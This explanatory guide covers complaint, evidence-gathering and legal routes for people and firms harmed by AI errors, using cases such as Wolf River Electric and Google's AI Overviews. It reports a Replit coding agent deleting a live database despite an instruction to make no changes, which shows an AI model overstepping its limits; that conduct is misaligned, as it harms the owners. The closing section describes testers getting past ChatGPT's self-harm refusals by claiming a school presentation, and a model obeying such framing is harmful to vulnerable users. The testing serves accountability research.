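# Getting AI errors corrected: complaint, appeal and legal routes for people and organisations harmed

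## Who is harmed by AI errors and what a remedy can be

AI systems answer search queries, help sort job and loan applications, and carry out tasks on websites and databases. When they make mistakes, the person harmed is often not the one using the system. An AI error is a false statement, wrong decision or mistaken action by an AI system in use. An affected outsider is a person or organisation harmed by such an error, whether or not it uses the system or is a customer.

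Two kinds of organisation can usually do something about an error. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with the chatbot ChatGPT. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, uses the system in its own work.

### Three kinds of error

The first kind is a false statement about a named person or firm. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. Former customers told them they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The claim appeared in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. No government had ever sued the company, according to *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

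A wrong decision can harm someone even if nobody else reads about it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed. They relied on face recognition software that had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photo of him.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only writing text, can take mistaken actions. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, none of whom had any part in the project. Lemkin recovered the data.

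Different errors need different remedies. The police can drop a charge and an engineer can restore a database, but an AI system may later repeat a false statement to another reader because it generates new text each time.

### How a false statement about a real person arises

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. It writes by choosing likely words one after another, without looking up a record about the person it is describing. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

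Their explanation starts from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random but plausible falsehoods, and use the model's own probabilities to separate the two. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output has a floor:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate at sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − (a term for poor calibration)

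The last two terms are usually small, so a model that is bad at sorting correct statements from incorrect ones must also write incorrect ones. Correct spelling is easy to sort from incorrect spelling because it follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates. After the first stage of training, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

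*PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models invent more about a subject the rarer it is in the training text. Much of what matters about a private person or a small firm, such as a court record or a past employer, is rare in that text. When the correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded, a false continuation can be more probable than the true one, according to the review of earlier work in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

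Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to rank their models discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, gives the example of a question about someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses looks better than one that admits ignorance. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

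Models decline some questions about people, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this safeguard fails. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to answer that it lacks the information. A familiar name switches the circuit off. This is harmless for the basketball player Michael Jordan, because the model has the facts about him. The circuit stays on for "Michael Batkin", a name the model has no information about, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched the circuit off themselves, the model wrote quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

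The same misfire happens without tampering when a person's name is familiar to the model but nothing else about them is. The finding comes from one small model and may not apply to newer ones. If it does, celebrities and people the model has no information about are fairly safe. The people at risk are those whose names appear online a few times, such as a local doctor, councillor or contractor.

Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A system with search fetches pages and writes its answer from them, so a page can supply the missing fact. But the page may be out of date, or the model may misreport an accurate one. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected examples of both for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Microsoft's Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing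 a 2006 article. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened an investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still running. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it materially unfair to the police. Perplexity, another assistant, attributed apparently invented quotations to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council. Kalai and colleagues add that models are still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

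The same question can also get different answers, because most systems choose partly at random among the likely next words. Answers can still vary without this randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

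This happens because servers process many people's requests in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result sometimes change which word is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can have the same effect. In Feynman's case both versions are true, but a sentence about someone's criminal record could vary in the same way, so that only some readers see the accusation.

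Search results also change from day to day, and companies update their models. A provider can therefore rerun a reported query in good faith and see nothing wrong, so proof of the original answer is very important.

### How often AI answers are wrong

The EBU and BBC study is the broadest recent test of AI assistants' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, which made claims that the cited page did not support or gave no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that are false, though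 it is often reported that way. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, which matters to the people quoted.

The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. On BBC answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is loose because one round had 362 answers and the other 237, and only the first included paid versions of some assistants. The EBU wrote in its 2025 press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. In July 2026, when the EBU called for accountability from AI companies, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still carried the October 2025 figures. The companies have since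 replaced the models that produced those figures.

In a newer test of Google's AI Overviews, the start-up Oumi, working for The New York Times, ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of short factual questions. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, Search Engine Land reports. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Google replied that the study has "serious holes". Search Engine Land's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that every Google search produces an Overview, but not all do.

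*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 55,393 queries from March and April 2026 and breaks the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims, though an unsupported claim may still be true. By Oumi's own summary, about half of all Overviews contained unsupported facts. The two results may be closer than they look, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of Overviews. If each Overview made six claims, and each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about half of the Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim.

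Chatbots did better than the AI summaries above search results in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The questions were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and the chatbots mostly debunked them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current and a few changed over time. In a separate trial on false claims circulating online, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, while others kept giving the wrong one.

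Almost none of this measures harm to named people. The testers asked about news, public facts and known rumours because they could check the answers. Nobody appears to have drawn a sample of private individuals and counted the false statements about them. The error rate for private individuals could be higher, because rare facts are harder to get right, or lower, because models decline some questions about strangers. The percentages also count a wrong date the same as an invented conviction, and they leave out decisions and agents' actions. Wolf River was affected by the answer to a search for its own name, however accurate Google was on average.

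*1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a small audit in which the firm Empirank checked 182 businesses that OpenAI's system had recommended. Empirank found 24 incorrect claims and could not confirm another 479. The audit probably caught few accusations, because it covered only businesses the system was recommending, and it did not track what any error cost.

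### Why outsiders are worse placed than users

People harmed by an AI system's error find out by luck unless they were using the system themselves. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* covers the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the killer of his own children. He saw the text because he was the user. Wolf River learned of the error about it because sales staff pressed departing customers for a reason. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning found out when people asked him about sexual misconduct allegations. He traced the allegations to an article that a news site in India had produced with a chatbot and that Microsoft's MSN portal had shown to Irish readers. Rejected job applicants are in a similar position because they see the rejection but not the score behind it.

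An outsider also has no account, chat history or contract with the provider. A feedback button under an answer is of little use to someone who never had the answer on their screen.

The size of the audience is harder still to establish. A newspaper has a print run and an archive, but an AI answer goes to one reader at a time, and only the company's logs could show how many people received it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* puts the number of people who use AI Overviews at more than two billion, but that figure doesn't show how many of them looked up a solar contractor in Minnesota. Wolf River could document US$388,000 in terminated contracts, but it put its lost sales for 2024 at nearly US$25 million. Most of the difference would be customers who never called. The Star reports that the claim also spread beyond Google, with competitors raising it with potential clients and people repeating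 it on Reddit.

Few readers will catch such an error for the outsider. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. BBC survey research, which the EBU cites, found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that people also tend to follow wrong automated advice because they miss the signs of error or rate the machine's judgement above their own (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*).

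### What a remedy can be

Getting an AI error fixed can mean at least seven different things, and a route that provides one may be useless for another. The first two are both called correction, and they are stopping the error from appearing and replacing it with the true information.

| Remedy | What the outsider gains | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the output | New readers no longer see the false statement | Earlier readers still believe it |
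| Putting the true information in its place | New readers learn the facts | Earlier readers still believe the error |
| Telling those who saw it | Earlier readers learn that the statement was false | It reaches only people whom the company can identify |
| Publishing a reply | The outsider's own account appears | The original claim may stay up beside it |
| Explaining a decision | The outsider learns the reasons and can contest them | The decision stands until someone changes it |
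| Compensation | Money for the loss | The error may continue, and the loss needs proof |
| A penalty on the company | The company has a reason to prevent the next error | A fine normally goes to the state |

For a firm that is losing customers, stopping the output is the urgent remedy, but it is harder than deleting a web page. The same error can return, perhaps in other words, after someone has reported it fixed. Because of this recurrence, removing one sentence does little if the claim can still come back. Google told reporters that it had acted quickly to fix the Wolf River problem, yet in late 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the statement that the company faced a lawsuit from the attorney general.

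Removing a false summary and correcting it also have different effects. If Google showed no summary for Wolf River, new customers would read nothing false, but a customer who had heard the rumour from a competitor would find no denial either. Telling earlier readers would help most with the damage already done. A provider that keeps chat logs could in principle notify the accounts that received the statement, though the notice would repeat the accusation to people who may have forgotten it. The right of reply, which lets someone named in a publication have their answer published there, requires a fixed place for the answer, and there is no such place when the system writes a new text for each reader.

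Explanation is a remedy mainly for wrong decisions. Someone in Williams's position needs to know that a face match led to the arrest before anyone can challenge the match, and the deployer, here the police, has that information. When an AI agent takes a mistaken action, the person or organisation harmed usually needs the action undone first, and then money for whatever cannot be restored.

Compensation generally requires a court ruling or a settlement. Courts can also issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, backed by a penalty. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overview answers (Bonk, 2026). Settlements sometimes produce results that fit none of the seven remedies. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its AI's false statements about his whereabouts during the US Capitol riot, and Meta settled in August 2025 by taking him on as an adviser on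 its AI.

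## Recording the error and finding who can fix it

Every remedy starts with proof of what the system wrote. Because answers change, an affected outsider should save the evidence before complaining to anyone.

### What to save, and why

1. Save the whole answer as a screenshot and as a PDF, with every collapsed part opened. A cropped picture leaves room for the objection that the missing part corrected the claim. In the complaint that accompanies Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the solar contractor pointed out that Google's note "Generative AI is experimental" appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more", and it attached a copy.
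2. Write down the date, time and time zone, the product and any version name, and the state of the account: free or paid, signed in or not, with memory on or off. The company needs these details to look for the answer in its logs, and they help rule out a personal setting as the cause.
3. Copy the exact prompt and everything earlier in the conversation. For a search, copy the web address too, because it contains the query. Opening the address later runs the search again, so it proves what someone asked but not what Google answered.
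4. Open each cited link, save the page and note whether it contains the claim. The result shows whether the website or the AI company has something to fix.
5. Repeat the query, starting a new chat each time. Use the same words first, then neutral ones such as the name alone, then try it signed out and on another device. Count every run, including the correct ones. Six false answers in twenty are much harder to dismiss than one screenshot.
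6. Ask someone with no stake in the matter to do the same and sign a dated note. This answers the suspicion that the outsider edited the picture or steered the chat. A customer who came across the claim unprompted is a better witness still.
7. Collect proof that the claim is false. This can be awkward, since nobody issues certificates of never having sued a firm. Wolf River used the Minnesota attorney general's own announcement of the 2022 solar lawsuit, which lists ten parties and does not mention the firm.
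8. List each loss with its date, the person's own words and the sum. Customers forget their reasons, so an email from the day they cancelled is worth more than a recollection a year later.

Someone harmed by a wrong decision may have no AI output to record, so they should keep the decision letter and an exact copy of the information they submitted. A reviewer can then check what information the system had. If an AI agent damages a database by mistake, whoever runs the database should copy the activity log before restoring a backup, because the restore may overwrite the log.

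### Where the evidence is weak

A few correct answers do not show that the error has gone. In the test where a model was asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, eight answers gave the rarer birthplace, so someone who asked 20 times would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it at least once. If the false claim doesn't appear in 20 independent runs, it could still appear in up to about 14% of answers (at 95% confidence). A handful of runs without the error is therefore not enough reason for an outsider to give up or for a company to close a complaint.

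The wording of an AI's answer can also change while the accusation stays the same. Wolf River Electric saved two AI Overviews for the same query, "wolf river electric lawsuit". In one, the firm was "currently facing" a lawsuit from the attorney general. In the other, the attorney general had sued it in 2022 along with other solar companies. A complaint should therefore describe the false claim as well as quote the sentences, or the AI company may block one version and leave the other.

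Dates matter most when an error recurs. The author James Keene is suing Google over AI Overviews that he says falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint lists statements from May 2025 and new ones from June 2026 onwards, long after he says he told Google about the error. No court has tested these allegations yet, but a dated series like this can show that an error recurred, which a single screenshot can't.

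Companies may also reply that the person reporting the error deliberately prompted the chatbot to produce it. The Star reports that Google's spokesman José Castañeda told reporters that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. He was responding to the claims in what became *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss in July 2026.

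Wolf River is open to this objection, because every query behind the Overviews quoted in its complaint contains "lawsuit" or "sued". It answers that Google suggested those words. Wolf River saved the suggestions that appeared when someone typed its name, including "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". It also saved the Google help page explaining that such suggestions reflect real searches. One saved web address has a field that seems to record what the user typed before accepting a suggestion, and that field contains only "wolf river". *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that a Munich court heard about a similar search, in which Google's autocomplete had supplied the word "scam".

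Other searches in the Wolf River case, from May 2025, are weaker evidence of what the public saw, even if the answers were false. They combine the firm's legal name, an executive's name, "attorney general" and "solar" or "lawsuit", which few customers would type together.

Anyone outside the company who wants to know how many people received a false answer should write to the company early and ask it to preserve its logs for the relevant query and dates, since companies may delete logs on a schedule. A court can later order the company to disclose them, and data protection law gives people in the EU a right to access their own data.

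A chatbot normally can't see other people's conversations, so when someone asks how often it has repeated a claim, it generates a plausible number in the same way that it generated the claim. It generates a promise not to repeat the claim in the same way too. These replies are worth saving as further outputs, but they don't show how many people read the claim or prove that it has been corrected.

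It also matters whether a reader believed the claim. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer falsely stating that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia dismissed the case in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not trusted the answer and quickly found it was wrong. An email in which a customer writes "I saw this and I'm cancelling" is therefore evidence of both belief and loss.

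### Who can change what

Several parties can be involved in an error before it reaches a reader, and one company may have more than one role. Google develops the model behind AI Overviews and also offers the product. Microsoft offers Copilot, but the product has run on models developed by OpenAI.

| Party | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Source website | The page that contains the false claim | An AI system that misreads a correct page, or a model that has already learned the claim |
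| Model developer | The model, in a later version, and the services it runs itself | Copies of the model that other people run |
| Company offering the product | The answers its product shows and the pages its search uses | Posts and articles that already repeat the claim |
| Deployer | Its own decision and records, and how it uses the system | The same error at another organisation |
| Person who reposts the output | The post, and a correction to the people who follow them | The AI system, and other people's copies |

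A complaint about a false statement can usually start with the company whose name is on the screen, because it can stop the answer without waiting for anyone else. A complaint about a wrong decision can usually start with the deployer. An employer, for example, can reconsider an application the same day, whatever its software supplier does. If the product carries no familiar name, its terms of use or privacy notice may identify the supplier. Otherwise, the person or organisation harmed can ask the deployer in writing which system it used and who supplied it.

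The links saved at the start can help show who can fix the error. If a cited page does contain the false claim, the outsider should write to the website and the AI company at the same time, because the AI system may keep using a stored copy after the page changes. If the answer has no links, an ordinary web search for the claim's distinctive words may turn up a source. Some chatbots let the user turn web search off. A claim that keeps appearing without search probably comes from the model, while one that appears only with search probably comes from a page or a misreading of one. Because answers vary, this comparison needs several runs with search on and several with it off.

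Sometimes more than one party has to act. In Dave Fanning's case, Microsoft could take the false article off MSN, but only the Indian news site could take down the original, and Fanning sued both. Starbuck's dispute with Meta began when he found an image on the social network X that contained text from Meta's AI. Whoever posted the image could delete it, but that would not have changed the AI's later answers.

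Errors are harder to get corrected when they come from an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the model's files and anyone can download them and run a copy. Meta's Llama, which produced the text about Starbuck, is open-weight. The developer can correct the next release but can't change a copy on somebody else's server. Whoever runs that copy can filter its answers, change its instructions or replace the model, so they are the party to approach. A screenshot of the text alone doesn't identify them, so the record must include the web address and product name. If someone runs the model privately and posts the result anonymously, the person or organisation harmed may be able to act only against the post.

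When an AI's claim appears in no source, the outsider has no web page to correct. According to Keene's complaint, Google attributed his supposed life sentence to a Wikipedia article that did not contain it. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* explains that in the Munich case the AI Overview had confused two publishers with other companies. Writing to the cited websites would achieve nothing in either case, because they had made no mistake. Saved copies of those pages support a complaint to the AI company, since they show that the falsehood arose in its own summary. When an answer cites nothing, an outsider can show only that they searched and found no source.

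### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric says it discovered the error through cancelled contracts around 2 September 2024. It tried and failed to correct the error with Google's own tools, then sued in March 2025.

The complaint quotes six Overviews from five queries, with the web address and a copy of each. It then goes through the pages they cited. The first Overview cited a Star Tribune article about hidden fees, a customer review on Angie's List, the attorney general's 2022 announcement and a local radio station's report on the same lawsuit. None reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, and the last two never mention the firm. The Star Tribune article mentions it because a homeowner in the story had contacted Wolf River after hearing its radio advertisements. Google's system seems to have attached the firm's name to real lawsuits against other companies. One Overview listed Wolf River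 among solar lenders, although it doesn't lend money.

The firm's record has a gap at the start. Google's search results date the Star Tribune article to 8 November 2024, so the Overview that cites it is probably later than the one staff found in September. The complaint quotes no text that clearly dates from that first discovery. All the losses that it itemises fall between 3 and 11 March 2025:

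| Date | What the customer did | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Cancelled a home solar contract, mentioning lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Refused a proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Cancelled a large solar contract although the chief executive said the claims were false | $150,000 |
| 11 March | A non-profit withdrew from a solar project and a lighting project | $174,044 |

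These add up to $390,124, slightly more than the $388,000 that The New York Times reported. The total includes the proposal of 4 March, which nobody had signed. It also counts prices rather than profits, so it doesn't subtract the cost of the panels that Wolf River no longer had to buy. The non-profit gave "several lawsuits in the last year" as its reason but didn't mention Google in the words the firm quotes. It could have heard the rumour from a competitor or on Reddit, where the firm had found a user repeating it on 27 February. The other entries link the loss more closely to an online search. Another customer sent in a screenshot of an Overview, so at least one outside reader saw the claim.

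The larger figures are estimates: $24.7 million for 2024 and, in a June 2025 estimate, $110 million to $210 million in total damages. The itemised deals all date from 2025, so none of them supports the 2024 figure. To make that figure convincing, the firm would need to show how its sales differed from what it would have sold without the Overviews, for example by comparing them with its sales in earlier years and with those of other solar installers in the state.

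Because of the $24.7 million figure, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled on 9 January 2026 that Google had tried too late to move the case to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In the United States, a company sued in another state's courts can often move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, but it must do so within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. The complaint asked only for more than $50,000 on each of its defamation counts, but the letter that came with it on 14 March 2025 gave the $24.7 million figure. Bryan ruled that the 30 days began with the letter, and Google did not file to move the case until 9 June.

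The case therefore went back to the Minnesota state court where it began, after seven months spent deciding which court should hear it. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and no court seems to have decided whether Google is liable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier AI defamation suits because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial losses.

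## Complaining to the company that runs the AI

Wolf River Electric tried Google's own tools before it went to court, but they didn't stop the false answers. Companies that run AI systems usually have several complaint channels, meaning forms, addresses or bodies that outsiders can use to report an error and ask for a remedy. These channels are handled by different teams, some of which may have no power to change what the system writes.

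### Five routes into one company

The quickest route is the thumbs-down button under an answer. To report a problem with an AI Overview, a reader clicks the button, selects "Report a problem", picks a category and can add details, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google uses this feedback to improve the product in general. It tells people who comment on search results that it won't reply to them directly. ChatGPT's thumbs-down button also leads to a more serious option, "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's reporting instructions.

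A content report is a request for the company to enforce its own rules or the law. OpenAI takes these reports through its *Report Content* web form. Anyone who thinks the content is illegal should explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act on a report with too little information.

Google's *Report content for legal reasons* introduces the company's legal removal form for all its products. Users of its Gemini chatbot can also choose "Report legal issue" in the menu under an answer, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

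A privacy request relies on data protection law. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers.

The fifth route is a letter from a lawyer to the company's legal department. It costs money, but the lawyer isn't limited to what a complaint form allows.

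| Route | Account needed? | Does it cover a false statement about someone? | What the person supplies | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, thumbs down | The answer must be on screen | Yes, as a "Safety or Legal concern" | Answers to a few prompts | News of any action "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI, content report | No | Yes, if it is illegal or breaks OpenAI's rules | A link if there is one, and detailed reasons | A receipt, then news of any action "as appropriate" |
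| OpenAI, privacy request | No | Yes, as inaccurate personal data | The data, links to chats, reasons, proof of identity and an email address | A case-by-case review, with no deadline given |
| Google, AI Overview feedback | No mention | Yes, as an inaccurate answer | A category and optional details | No direct reply |
| Google, Gemini feedback | Yes | Yes, as an inaccurate answer | One click, which also sends the conversation | No mention of a reply |
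| Google, Gemini legal report | The answer must be on screen | Yes, if a legal reason fits | A reason, then whatever the next screens require | No mention of a deadline or appeal |
| Google, legal removal form | No mention | Yes, if it breaks the law or the person's rights | Depends on the product | No mention of a deadline, reasons or appeal |

An outsider complaining to Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic or xAI can look for the same five routes. The privacy notice is a good place to start, because EU data protection law requires it to include the company's contact details.

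All these forms are about content, so they suit a false statement much better than a rejected job application or a deleted database. For those, the deployer is usually the one to approach.

### Using the forms as an outsider

OpenAI asks people making a privacy request for links to the chats in which the information appeared. Someone who heard about the answer from a customer has no such link. The simplest solution is to ask the customer to create a shared link, a web page with a copy of the conversation. The person complaining can include that link in the privacy request and also report it directly. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* confirms that reporting doesn't require signing in. Anyone with the link can also read the accusation, so the customer should delete it once the complaint is over.

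If the customer has already deleted the chat, the outsider can try to get the same answer in a new one. If that fails, a screenshot is better than nothing.

Proving the error is the harder part, because OpenAI judges accuracy from what the person sends. It says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision or another authoritative document counts in favour of removal. Someone ChatGPT has falsely described as a convicted criminal could send a criminal record certificate, if their country issues them.

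OpenAI weighs accuracy against other factors, including the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and the public interest in keeping it available. Many of these factors make more sense for a true but old or embarrassing fact, such as a conviction from twenty years ago, than for an invented crime, which there is no public interest in keeping available. It therefore helps a local doctor or councillor to begin the request with evidence that the statement is false. Otherwise the reviewer may treat it as a request to hide unwelcome information about a professional, which OpenAI is more likely to refuse.

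Companies can't use this route for themselves because it covers only personal data, which means data about individuals. Wolf River's chief executive could have asked for a false statement about himself to be removed, but the company would have had to file a content report or send a letter.

OpenAI treats content reports as confidential between the reporter and the company. Google may send a copy of a legal notice to Lumen, a public database of removal requests run by Harvard researchers. Lumen removes the sender's phone number, email and postal address, but Google doesn't mention removing the sender's name or the disputed statement. Someone complaining about a false accusation should write the notice as if strangers will read it. A sentence such as "The claim that I have a criminal conviction is false" is enough, with the details in an attachment if the form allows one.

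Language can also be an obstacle. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, the company asks people to write in English and replies in English even when they use another language. Its official contact point for users in the EU is an AI chat window on its help site, though it also gives a telephone number.

Adults can use a Google form to report images or videos of themselves that someone made with Gemini without their consent. They need a personal Google account and have to verify their identity with a selfie. A report can lead Google to act on a breach of its rules, but the form is easy to mistake for a removal request. People who want illegal content removed have to use the general legal form instead.

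### Which routes reach someone who can act

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish how often each route leads to a correction, so any ranking of the routes has to be based on what the companies say each team does.

Feedback buttons are probably the weakest route for an individual complaint. Google has specially trained staff who review Gemini feedback, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. But it separates the feedback from the sender's account, which would make it hard to follow up on a particular case.

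The people who receive content reports can act on them, but often not in the way an outsider needs. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a mix of automated systems and trained reviewers. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its moderation policy of July 2026, lists possible responses such as warning a user, closing an account, disabling a shared conversation, hiding a custom chatbot, deleting a forum post or blocking a search result. Most of these act against a user who posted something. When ChatGPT falsely claims that someone committed a crime, the user may have done nothing wrong, and closing that user's account would not stop ChatGPT from making the claim again.

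Blocking a search result could help when the claim comes from a web page. OpenAI also has a Model Quality team that may review reported websites and filter out unreliable ones. A content report is therefore most likely to help when the person reporting can name the page that contains the error. If the page is correct and the AI system misread it, filtering it might remove a good source.

Among OpenAI's forms, the privacy request best fits a false statement about a person, because its purpose is to stop the information from appearing in answers. OpenAI has not always offered this, though. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. 80 Level's *OpenAI under fire once again over ChatGPT spitting out misinformation* reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because this was technically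 impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* describes the form as a way to limit the damage that is unlikely to solve the underlying problem. Because the form is for removing information, a person who wants ChatGPT to give the right birthday may find that it gives none.

The help page gives no deadline for answering a privacy request, although EU law normally allows a company one month. People can take a refusal to their data protection authority, as the page explains, so the company has more reason to answer a privacy request than a thumbs-down click.

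A lawyer's letter reaches people at the company who can weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of a fix. In it, the lawyer can describe every version of the false claim, ask the company to preserve its logs and set a date for a reply. The letter also proves when the company learned of the error, which may matter in court. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can send the same facts by recorded delivery. No one seems to have measured how much faster the company acts when the letter comes from a law firm.

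Google's help page now warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", but that is not a reason to drop a complaint. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) points out that disclaimers may not be enough to avoid liability after a preliminary Munich ruling against Google.

It usually makes sense to send two complaints on the same day. A person can send a privacy request and a content report, and a firm can send a letter with either a content report or a legal removal form. Both complaints should describe the false claim in the same words and say which remedy the sender wants. If only one team replies, the sender can forward that reply to the other team.

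### What happens after a report

OpenAI tells people who use its form to expect a receipt, and says it will then let them know about any action "as appropriate". For the UK, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports and complaints, with longer for complex ones. But OpenAI says it will follow up only if it needs more information or has something to add. Someone in the UK who hears nothing after two weeks therefore can't tell whether a reviewer rejected their report, acted on it or hasn't opened it.

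Users can appeal if OpenAI acts against their own content or activity, but its moderation policy describes no appeal for an outsider whose report leads to no action.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for false statements about people, though it gives exact totals for some other matters, such as 126,597 reports to a US child protection centre in the first half of 2026. According to Google's legal removal page, the company's transparency report covers removal requests from copyright owners and governments. The page doesn't mention data on requests from private individuals.

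OpenAI also publishes data files on reports from the EU, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The files sort reports by the violation the reporter alleged and give the median time to act in hours. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 300 hours, the category would show 2 hours, even if almost every report belonged to the slowest group. An action can be a warning or a closed account, so even a complete count of actions would not show how many false statements stopped appearing.

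ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026 and will face stricter EU duties from January 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*. These duties may lead to better data.

### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested what happens to reports sent to OpenAI. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* gives the results. The test covered content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, not false claims about third parties.

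The researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. On 16 September they held two conversations with the model, which the Center calls ChatGPT-5. To get past its refusals, they sometimes told it that their question was for a presentation. The next day they picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each separately through the Report Content form, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. They then watched the girl's email inbox for two weeks.

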